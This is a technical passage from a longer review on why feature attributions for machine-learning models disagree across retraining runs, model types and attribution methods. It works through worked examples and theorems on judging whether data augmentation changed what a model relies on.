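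Rankings can also become more stable if researchers group the features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer after another. Afifi trained six designs with four seeds each and used gradients to find which location mattered most to each choice. Two networks of the same design agreed on that location 50–52% of the time, compared with about 2% expected by chance among 50 customers. Retraining would therefore still often change the explanation for why the vehicle went to a certain customer. The networks agreed more often, 63–99% of the time, on which group of inputs, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times, mattered most.

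*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* examined networks that distinguished virus-infected cells from healthy ones. Some molecules that ranked among the most important in one training run fell below the median in another. The ten highest-ranked biological processes also tended to differ between runs, which suggests that the networks were not merely swapping molecules within the same process. Even so, random forests trained on the top-ranked molecules usually performed about as well as forests trained on all of them. Several different sets of molecules evidently contained enough information for the task, so the networks could use different evidence without losing accuracy.

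### Models of different kinds

Developers sometimes change the type of model when they augment the data, for example because more data makes a more complex model practical. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that changing the model type alone can change the attributions considerably. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tables, with three seeds each. It kept only the test cases to which all five models gave the same label (68.3% on average) and compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models.

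Across 93,510 comparisons, the average Spearman correlation between attributions was 0.676 for two tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. On a table of census data, the tree-based model XGBoost ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor who checked whether sex was among the leading features would have flagged only the logistic regression, although both models gave the same people the same labels.

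The models' predictions were less alike than this suggests, because two models count as agreeing even if one gives a person a 51% chance of a high income and the other gives 99%.

Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the attribution methods. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these may use different references and explain different outputs. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five of the tables, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana's explanation is that LIME fits a linear model to every prediction, which makes different kinds of model look more alike. The experiment can't show whether the gap shrank for that reason or because all the models were now explained with the same method.

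To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana compared models trained on identical splits of 20 tables. The attributions of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper concludes that training variance explains none of the gap. But with its default settings, which the main study used, XGBoost trains every tree on all the rows and columns, so changing the seed has no effect. Tsai and colleagues also found that XGBoost's prediction error did not vary across five seeds. The control therefore probably compared each XGBoost model with an identical copy, and it provides little evidence about models whose training is random.

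A separate experiment included such models.

| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The feature rankings of two neural networks were only slightly more similar than those of a neural network and a model of another kind. Retraining a neural network may therefore change the ranking almost as much as replacing it with a decision tree. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the paper's main claim that the type of model determines the explanation.

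### What averaging repairs and what it hides

One response to this variation is to train several copies of a model and average their attributions. Suppose each copy's scores consist of a shared pattern plus independent random deviations, and the scores of two copies correlate at $r$. The averages of two separate groups of $n$ copies then correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r} .$$

With $r = 0.25$, averages over 15 copies would correlate at 0.83. The formula is for Pearson's correlation and applies only roughly to rankings. The gain is also smaller if the deviations are not independent. In experiments by Black and colleagues, ensembles (groups of models that predict together) roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures.

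Averaging the copies' attributions is a remedy if the developer deploys the whole ensemble. For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the average of the copies' attributions equals the attribution of their average output, provided that the reference is the same, so it describes the system that makes the decisions. Black and colleagues' ensembles vote on a label instead of averaging outputs, so their averaged gradients only summarise the individual members.

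Small ensembles may not make attributions much more consistent. Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 0.34 for ensembles of three chest X-ray networks, compared with 0.33 for single networks. Averaging may have made the differences between attributions smaller, but their classifier could still detect them.

If the developer deploys only one of the copies, a stable average may not describe any of the models they could choose. Suppose most reviews that name the studio Meridian also name the same director, so a classifier can use either name. The table shows invented weights for ten original and ten augmented copies.

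| Copies | "Meridian" | Director's name |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1–5 | 2 | 0 |
| Original, 6–10 | 0 | 2 |
| Augmented, 1–10 | 1 | 1 |

The average weights are 1 and 1 both before and after augmentation, but every model has changed. Deleting "Meridian" from a review lowers its score by 2 points or not at all in the original copies, and by 1 point in the augmented ones. Something similar may happen in practice. Thackshanaramana cites work by Bensmail (2025) in which the explanations of retrained models formed distinct clusters.

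Averaging can also cancel opposite effects. For one German Credit applicant, Black and colleagues found features that counted towards a prediction in some networks and against it in others. If such a feature's average attribution were close to zero, the feature would seem unimportant even if every network used it.

The researchers in the multi-omics study recommend checking how much the scores vary across several training runs before deciding which molecules are important. Thackshanaramana proposes scoring each input by the average correlation between several models' attributions for it. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data sets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere. A developer could still use the score to find inputs on which the original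 copies agree, where a change after augmentation is easier to detect.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) explores adversarial training as another way to make explanations more consistent in education. A developer who uses it on the augmented model should also use it on the original one, or the comparison will mix the effects of adversarial training and augmentation.

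### Reading a before-and-after correlation

Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.822 for the model of mothers' distress is well above the average of 0.25 between pairs of Black and colleagues' German Credit networks, measured without any change to the data, but below the average of 0.990 between pairs of Tsai and colleagues' random forests. Neither average can replace a baseline from retrained copies of Wang and colleagues' model, because how much attributions vary with retraining depends on the model, the data, the attribution method and the inputs explained.

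Dorneles and colleagues found median correlations below 0.5, which can be roughly compared with results from Black and colleagues' image networks. When those networks differed only in their seed, their attributions had average Pearson correlations of 0.61 on photographs of clothing and 0.92 on images of tissue. These higher correlations make it plausible that augmentation had some effect beyond random variation in Dorneles and colleagues' study. But Black and colleagues used plain gradients and different networks, so the effect could be much smaller than the low correlations suggest.

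A retraining spread of zero can also mislead. Liu's correlation of 0.96 after SMOTE came from gradient boosting. If that algorithm did no random sampling, retraining it with a new seed would give a correlation of exactly 1, and any drop would look like an effect of augmentation. But removing a few ordinary applicants from the training data might also lower the correlation. For such models, copies trained on slightly different samples of the original data are a more useful baseline than copies trained with different seeds.

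When attributions vary greatly between seeds, comparing them before and after augmentation can reveal little about whether the model relies on the same evidence. Even without augmentation, the feature rankings of two German Credit networks with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.25, while unrelated rankings would average about 0. Even if augmentation made a network rely on entirely different features, the correlation might fall by only about 0.25, and the developer would need many retrained copies to distinguish that drop from chance.

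## Why attribution methods disagree with one another

Two attribution methods can rank features differently for the same trained model and input, even with enough samples to make sampling error negligible. A developer who uses SHAP to compare models trained with and without augmentation may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who uses gradients.

### How often methods conflict, and what practitioners do

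Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four data sets. One was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. The others were German Credit, ImageNet and a collection of news articles. Besides feature, rank and sign agreement, they used Spearman's correlation and two further measures. Signed rank agreement counts a shared top feature only if its rank and sign both match. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

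For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when the features were large regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were pixels.

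Some of these measures are less informative than others. On COMPAS, the study computed feature agreement for the top five of seven features, and two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was much weaker.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a second study, 25 participants, 12 of them from the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could choose one or neither. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third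 concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who said they had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

### Three correct answers for one function

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. A model with two features and the output $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ shows this. Its output for the input (3, 1) is 9.

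The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right) = (2x_1x_2,\; x_1^2) = (6, 9).$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds about 0.06 to the output, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 adds 0.09, so $x_2$ ranks first.

Integrated gradients divide up the change from a reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the path consists of the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, and the scores are

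$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 3\int_0^1 6\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 6, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\int_0^1 9\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 3.$$

Now $x_1$ ranks first.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. With the same reference, $f(3, 0) = 0$ and $f(0, 1) = 0$, so each feature adds nothing if it comes first and 9 if it comes second. Both features therefore receive 4.5.

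All three calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with $x_1x_2$, and they also show how much attributions depend on the reference. In the example above, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both become (0, 9) if the reference is (3, 0), and (9, 0) if it is (0, 1), so a developer can give all the credit to either feature by choosing the reference.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that differences in the reference cause most of the disagreement. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups:

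- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity.
- Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation measure effects from a reference built into the method, often zero.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network, let the user choose the reference.
- DeepSHAP and expected gradients average over many references to approximate Shapley values.

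Koenen and Wright generated data with known effects, trained 200 networks, and checked how closely each feature's attributions followed its true effect across 1,000 test cases. With standardised inputs, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods all followed the true effects closely. For continuous features, the correlations between plain gradients and the true effects scattered around zero. But plain gradients were nearly perfect at picking out the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome when the effects were linear. A method can therefore be good at finding which features matter even if it is useless for dividing a prediction among features.

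The simulated features were uncorrelated, and their effects added up without interactions. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ for $x_1^2x_2$ even with the same reference, because its features interact. Differences in the reference may therefore explain less of the disagreement in real data than in these simulations.

Sarpong and Commey propose that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path, a way of perturbing inputs, and a value function, which defines the output when features are absent. This is a good reason not to read much into a conflict between, say, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, but taken literally it is too strict. If a model only adds up separate contributions from its features, integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same single reference always agree. The gap between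 (6, 3) and (4.5, 4.5) therefore shows that the features interact, even though the two methods do not share a path.

### Preferences that come from the method

Some methods also tend to give high scores to certain words or positions whatever the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by fine-tuning two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. They trained each model with ten seeds, applied six attribution methods, and recorded which position received the highest score.

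Without bias, each of the 20 positions should rank first equally often. The table shows how far the actual distribution was from even for sequences of full stops and commas. A distance of 0 means the distribution is perfectly even, and larger distances mean more bias.

| Attribution method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
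| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients spread their top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

All six methods were applied to the same networks, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.07 can't come from the networks alone. The gradient's emphasis on the first word could still be accurate, since a network that has learned nothing useful may respond more strongly to that word.

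In all six combinations of model and data set, the method whose favoured positions differed most from the other methods' was also the furthest from an even distribution. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be biased. However, this pattern is partly a result of how the methods are compared, because if most of them are close to an even distribution, the one furthest from it will usually be furthest from the others too.

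A method's own preferences are present both before and after augmentation, so they raise the agreement between the two models. Suppose a share $p$ of the variance in each model's scores comes from a preference that is identical in both. The rest reflects what each model relies on, and correlates at $c$ between the models. If the two parts are independent, the measured correlation is

$$p + (1-p)\,c .$$

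With $p = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$, the measured correlation is 0.70. A method that ignored the model's weights would have $p = 1$ and give a correlation of 1, however much augmentation had changed the model.

Retrained copies of the original model solve only part of this problem. Their attributions contain the same preference, so if $c$ is 0.9 between copies, their measured correlation is 0.94. The developer can then see that 0.70 is low. But the measured gap is only 0.24, while the true gap is 0.40, so a smaller change could easily go unnoticed.

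A study of toxic molecules shows that such stability can be misleading. Chemists can write the same molecule as different lines of text, such as "CCO" or "OCC" for ethanol. In *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict from such text whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, then applied eight attribution methods to different texts for the same molecule. The explanations differed significantly between texts, and they varied about as much in models with random weights.

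Hartog and colleagues also measured how much of the total score fell on structural alerts, groups of atoms that experts associate with toxicity. This share was similar across training procedures, including one that augmented the data by using several texts per molecule. It was also similar in randomised models, which had learned nothing about toxicity, so the similar shares with and without augmentation don't show that both models relied on the alerts. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the attributions reflect how the text is divided into characters more than what the model has learned.

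Their choice of methods may have contributed to the inconsistency, since six of the eight use the transformer's attention layers. They also averaged the scores over the numbers that represent each character, and this kind of averaging sharply reduced agreement in Zaman and Belinkov's study of translations.

Khasanova and Tetko (2026) argue in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* that methods may also disagree because the model is inaccurate. They trained an accurate model to recognise groups of atoms, and all five of their attribution methods highlighted the correct atoms. When they made a toxicity model less accurate by corrupting its training labels, agreement between the methods fell gradually, then sharply once accuracy had dropped to about 0.65.

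If this holds more widely, augmentation that improves accuracy will also make the methods agree more, so the choice of method will matter more for the original model than for the augmented one. Low accuracy may also have contributed to the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. Their neural network for German Credit was 64% accurate, although labelling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. However, the methods in Khasanova and Tetko's study may have agreed partly because integrated gradients, their version of SHAP and occlusion all used zeros as the reference.

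### Reading several methods together

Suppose augmentation turned the model $x_1^2x_2$ into $3x_1x_2$. Both models give 9 for the input (3, 1). The table shows each method's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$, with zero as the reference where a method needs one.

| Attribution method | Original model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 and 9 | 3 and 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 and 3 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
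| Shapley value | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Occlusion | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |

The methods disagree here, and again all of them are correct. Setting either feature to zero gives an output of 0 in both models, so occlusion and the Shapley value show no change between them. But doubling $x_1$ raises the output to 36 in the original model and only 18 in the augmented one. A developer who wants to know what happens when a feature is absent can rely on occlusion. The gradient is the relevant method for measuring how strongly the output responds to a small change in $x_1$, and it is half as large in the augmented model.

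When two attribution methods disagree, the developer should rule out technical causes before interpreting the result. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring approximation error, checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and comparing their references and value functions. Any remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference between the quantities the methods estimate, as in the table.

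If every method shows stability when compared with its own baseline from retrained models, the two models probably behave alike in every respect the methods measure, at least on the inputs tested. Agreement among a gradient, a Shapley value and occlusion is more convincing than agreement among three versions of SHAP. Even then, the methods may all miss the same change, for example because they use a reference that hides it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence for models trained this way.

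If every method shows a change beyond its own baseline, the augmented model very likely computes a different function near the tested inputs. Exact gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function and the settings, so identical functions would receive identical scores under the same settings. The change may still be harmless. For example, if augmentation doubled all the contributions to the log-odds, every score would double but the ranking would stay the same. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion might all show a change merely because augmentation had trained the model on inputs that resemble masked ones.

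A majority among attribution methods does not reliably settle a disagreement, because some methods estimate the same quantity. In the table, two methods show a change and two do not. Adding KernelSHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values, would create a three-to-two majority for stability without adding any information about the models.

Related methods often duplicate one another. Koenen and Wright cite proofs that gradient times input matches one form of layer-wise relevance propagation in networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. If such a network also has no added constants, one version of DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores. Integrated gradients does too, because the gradient is then constant along the path from zero. Since all four methods would give identical scores, their agreement would count as one piece of evidence.

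The overlap is usually less extreme. If the errors of $n$ methods are equally large and correlate with one another at $\rho$, the methods together are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five methods whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2.

### Choosing the method after seeing the results

A developer who hopes that a model still relies on the same evidence after augmentation can run several attribution methods and report the one with the highest agreement between the attributions before and after. Suppose each of six methods has a 20% chance of wrongly showing stability. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%. The chance would be lower for related methods, but trying different references and similarity measures would raise it.

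This can happen without any intent to deceive. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues often preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and a developer who expects stability will find a stable ranking more intuitive. Deliberate selection is also possible. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examines a different kind of explanation, which describes how an input would have to change to receive another decision. It found that a malicious user could choose among several such explanations to include or exclude particular features at will.

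Measuring faithfulness does not resolve the disagreement, because there are also many faithfulness metrics to choose from. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that this leaves users unsure how to proceed. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. When Kamp and colleagues applied two common metrics to their models trained on random labels, nearly all the values were close to zero, so the metrics did not reveal the plain gradient's strong bias.

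The safest course is to choose the method, its settings, the similarity measure and the equivalence margin before training the augmented model. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist covers most of what readers need to know about the method. Its ten items are:

1. the model and the output explained
2. the features, and any processing of the scores for display
3. the reference
4. the value function or the way of perturbing inputs
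5. the path or sampling design
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and random seeds
8. a check that the scores depend on the trained model
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failure modes that apply

Completing the checklist separately for the original and augmented models would show whether the reference had changed between them. But a developer could still report selectively, by completing it perfectly for one method after discarding five others. To prevent this, the developer should also list every method they tried, with its result, and state which one they had chosen in advance.

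## What mathematics says about inferring reliance from attributions

Attribution scores can match even when the original and augmented models respond differently to a change in a feature. Two models that make the same predictions can also get different scores. Both can happen even if a developer chooses the attribution method in advance, computes its scores exactly, and uses the same reference input for both models, which rules out sampling error and mismatched settings as the cause.

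### Equal scores, different responses

In the toy film-review example, the scores matched while the responses differed because two words interacted. This can also happen without any interaction. Suppose the original model computes $f = x_1 + x_2$, and augmentation turns it into $g = 3x_1 - 2x_1^2 + x_2$. With (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input, both models output 0 at the reference and 2 at the input. The slope of $g$ with respect to $x_1$ is $3 - 4x_1$, so integrated gradients give

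$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (3 - 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1 .$$

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is also 1, because moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds $3 - 2 = 1$ to the output whether or not $x_2$ is present. The second feature also contributes 1. Both methods therefore give the attributions (1, 1) for both models.

Yet raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 increases $f$ to 2.1 and lowers $g$ to 1.88. A third model, $h = \min(2x_1, 1) + x_2$, also receives the attributions (1, 1), but its output doesn't change. The table shows the three outputs when $x_2$ is 1.

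| $x_1$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.88 | 2 |

For models like these, which add up separate contributions, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion that sets $x_1$ to zero all depend only on the rows for 0 and 1. The plain gradient differs between the models. At $x_1 = 1$, it is 1 for $f$, −1 for $g$ and 0 for $h$. If $x_1$ were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under $f$, lower it under $g$ and leave it unchanged under $h$.

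### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

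The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the reference must include values of the feature outside the range of changes in question. For example, a reference of 0 qualifies if the developer asks what happens between 0.9 and 1.1. Second, for any behaviour the developer wants to detect, the class of possible models must contain models that have that behaviour inside the range and follow any two-piece linear shape outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour is piecewise linear.

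Now suppose the developer wants to know whether the output rises or falls with $x_1$ near the input. A test is any rule that reads the attribution and answers "falls" with some probability. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" over all models with the rising behaviour, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all models with the falling behaviour. The theorem states that

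$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof uses models that depend on $x_1$ alone. By completeness and linearity, the score of $x_1$ is then the output at the input minus the average output over the reference. The behaviour being tested fixes the output near the input but leaves the rest of the function free. Changing the function where the reference lies changes the average, which can give $x_1$ any score. The class therefore contains a model that rises near the input and one that falls there, both with the same attribution. A test based on the attribution returns "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

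The same trick gives different scores to models that behave identically near the input. If we keep the outputs of $f$ unchanged where $x_1$ is above 0.5 but triple its slope in $x_1$ below 0.5, the score of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues studied single models, but their result applies directly to augmentation. Even if the developer knows exactly how the original model behaves, a matching SHAP attribution doesn't show how the augmented model behaves near the input, because the model class contains models with that attribution whose output rises, falls or stays flat there.

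### Equal predictions, different scores

Now suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data. The models $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $12x_1 - 10x_2$ then make the same predictions on this data, but their attributions for the input (1, 1) are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (12, −10).

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a related result for functions that are constant on the cells of a grid and average zero. If all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, a SHAP explanation rules out no pattern of predictions on the data that the explained prediction doesn't already rule out. This is because you can always change the function away from the line to produce the given SHAP values without changing its predictions on the line.

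The difference between (2, 0) and (1, 1) matters if one feature can appear without the other. Let $x_1$ record whether a review names the studio Meridian and $x_2$ whether it names a director who has worked only there. If the director moves to another studio, a review that names only the director gets 0 from the model $2x_1$ and 1 from $x_1 + x_2$. The attributions showed a real difference in reliance that no test on the old reviews could detect.

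If the two columns hold the same temperature, recorded once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit and then standardised, their values will always match. The models still differ in what they rely on, since someone could edit one column by hand. But this difference matters in practice only if a fault corrupts one of the columns.

Thackshanaramana overlooks such cases in a theoretical argument that, with enough data, tree-based models with identical predictions will have the same SHAP rankings because they converge to the same function. However, more data determine a function only at the inputs they cover. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, one tree can split on $x_1$ and another on $x_2$, however many rows there are.

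The choice of SHAP version can also hide the difference. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions. Interventional SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones, while observational SHAP fills them in based on those values. When $x_1 = x_2$, each feature determines the other, so if the features average zero, observational SHAP gives (1, 1) to both models, crediting $x_2$ even in the one that never uses it. Chen and colleagues also found this in real data, where body mass index received credit in a mortality model that didn't have it as an input.

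Interventional SHAP is therefore the better choice for questions about reliance. In an experiment on loan applicants, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional scores. However, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values for which it had little or no training data, where its outputs may depend on chance details of training.

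### The set of equally accurate models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the models in a class that predict about equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a chosen benchmark model. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by replacing the feature's value with one from an unrelated row and dividing the resulting expected loss by the original one. The lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set give the range of possible reliance on that feature.

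For example, suppose the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and the noise and both features have variance 1. Every model of the form $a x_1 + (2-a)x_2$ has a mean squared error of 1. Replacing $x_1$ with a value from another row raises the error to $1 + 2a^2$. The ratio of the new error to the original is 1 for $a = 0$, 3 for $a = 1$ and 9 for $a = 2$, so equally accurate models range from no reliance on $x_1$ to heavy reliance.

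When the range is this wide, the developer can infer little about the augmented model's reliance from its accuracy. The developer may not need attributions if the range is narrow, because every sufficiently accurate model in the class must then rely on the feature to about the same degree. Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. They could compute the range for linear and kernel-based models, but described computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

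Features don't have to be identical for the range to be wide. Take two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, and start from the most accurate linear model. Moving a weight of $t$ from $x_2$ to $x_1$ changes each prediction by $t(x_1 - x_2)$, which increases the mean squared error by

$$2t^2(1-\rho) .$$

For $t = 1$, the increase is 1 when the correlation is 0.5 but only 0.02 when it is 0.99. A model can therefore replace one highly correlated feature with another with almost no loss of accuracy, which helps explain why the ranking of these features can change after retraining.

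### Why no single ranking fits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* contains a theorem about such features. It defines three properties of a feature ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by the word.

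The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, $j$ scores higher in some model and $k$ scores higher in another. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must rank one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If it is also stable, it ranks $j$ above $k$ for every model, including one where $k$ scores higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

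This does little more than restate the assumption, so the theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds. The paper argues that it holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Correlation alone is not enough, although the paper's subtitle suggests it is. If only $x_1$ affects the outcome and its correlation with $x_2$ is 0.5, then with enough data every accurate linear model will rank $x_1$ first. The paper's simulations show that unequal effects can stabilise a ranking, but the results conflict on how unequal the effects must be. At a correlation of 0.9, the order stopped flipping in one experiment once the effects differed by 0.2. In another, it still flipped 19% of the time when they differed by 0.7.

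The purpose determines which property to give up. A developer who wants to describe one deployed model can keep faithfulness and completeness, but retraining may reverse the ranking. A fixed ranking is stable and complete, but if the features are interchangeable, it will be wrong for half the models. Averaging attributions over many retrained models ties interchangeable features, so the ranking is no longer complete.

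Giving up completeness usually makes the most sense for a comparison before and after augmentation. The developer can then treat interchangeable features as tied and compare their combined score. The models $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $12x_1 - 10x_2$ all give the pair a total of 2. This total doesn't show how a model would behave if the features' values diverged, so it is suitable only where that is unlikely or unimportant.

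### How augmentation changes a correlation

Augmentation can make features more or less interchangeable. In the invented example below, a developer adds 100 synthetic reviews to an original 100. In one version, a generator has learned that the studio and the director go together, so it always includes both names or neither. In the other, the developer inserts or removes each name independently.

| Names in the review | Original reviews | Generator keeps names together | Names varied independently |
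|---|---|---|---|
| Studio and director | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Studio only | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Director only | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Neither | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

By the formula above, moving weight from one name to the other raises the loss by $0.4t^2$ without augmentation, $0.2t^2$ with the generator and $1.2t^2$ with independent variation. Other things being equal, the generator should therefore increase the retraining spread and independent variation should reduce it. Attributions could become less stable with the generator even though it favours neither name.

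If two features are equal in every row, standard SMOTE keeps them equal, because any point between two rows with $x_1 = x_2$ also has $x_1 = x_2$. A generator that models the columns imperfectly may produce rows where they differ.

When augmentation adds rows in which two previously identical features differ, the labels of those rows determine which of the features the model learns to use. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ throughout the original data, so that $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ both fit, and augmentation adds the row (1, 0). A label of 2 favours $2x_1$, and a label of 1 favours $x_1 + x_2$. The choice depends on the person or generator that labelled the row, not on the original data. Accuracy on the original test set would be the same either way.

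A change in correlation can alter the scores of an unchanged model, just as a change in a feature's average can. Consider the model $2x_1$ and an input one standard deviation above average on both features. If the features are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, observational SHAP gives the first feature a score of $2 - \rho$ and the second a score of $\rho$. If augmentation lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.40 and the developer computes observational SHAP from the augmented data, the scores change from (1.2, 0.8) to (1.6, 0.4). Interventional SHAP gives (2, 0) in both cases.

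### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

One reply to these theorems is that they concern worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity and sensitivity as minimums over every model in a class, but ordinary training does not select for models that mislead developers. The original and augmented models also usually share an architecture and much of their data, so a coincidence like the one between $f$ and $g$ may be rare.

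To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed an average case. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they found that a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the slope for 25% to 50% of models. The result as stated appears to need a further condition, such as reference values that average zero. With $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ for only about 2% of models, because a reference close to the input makes the attribution behave much like a gradient.

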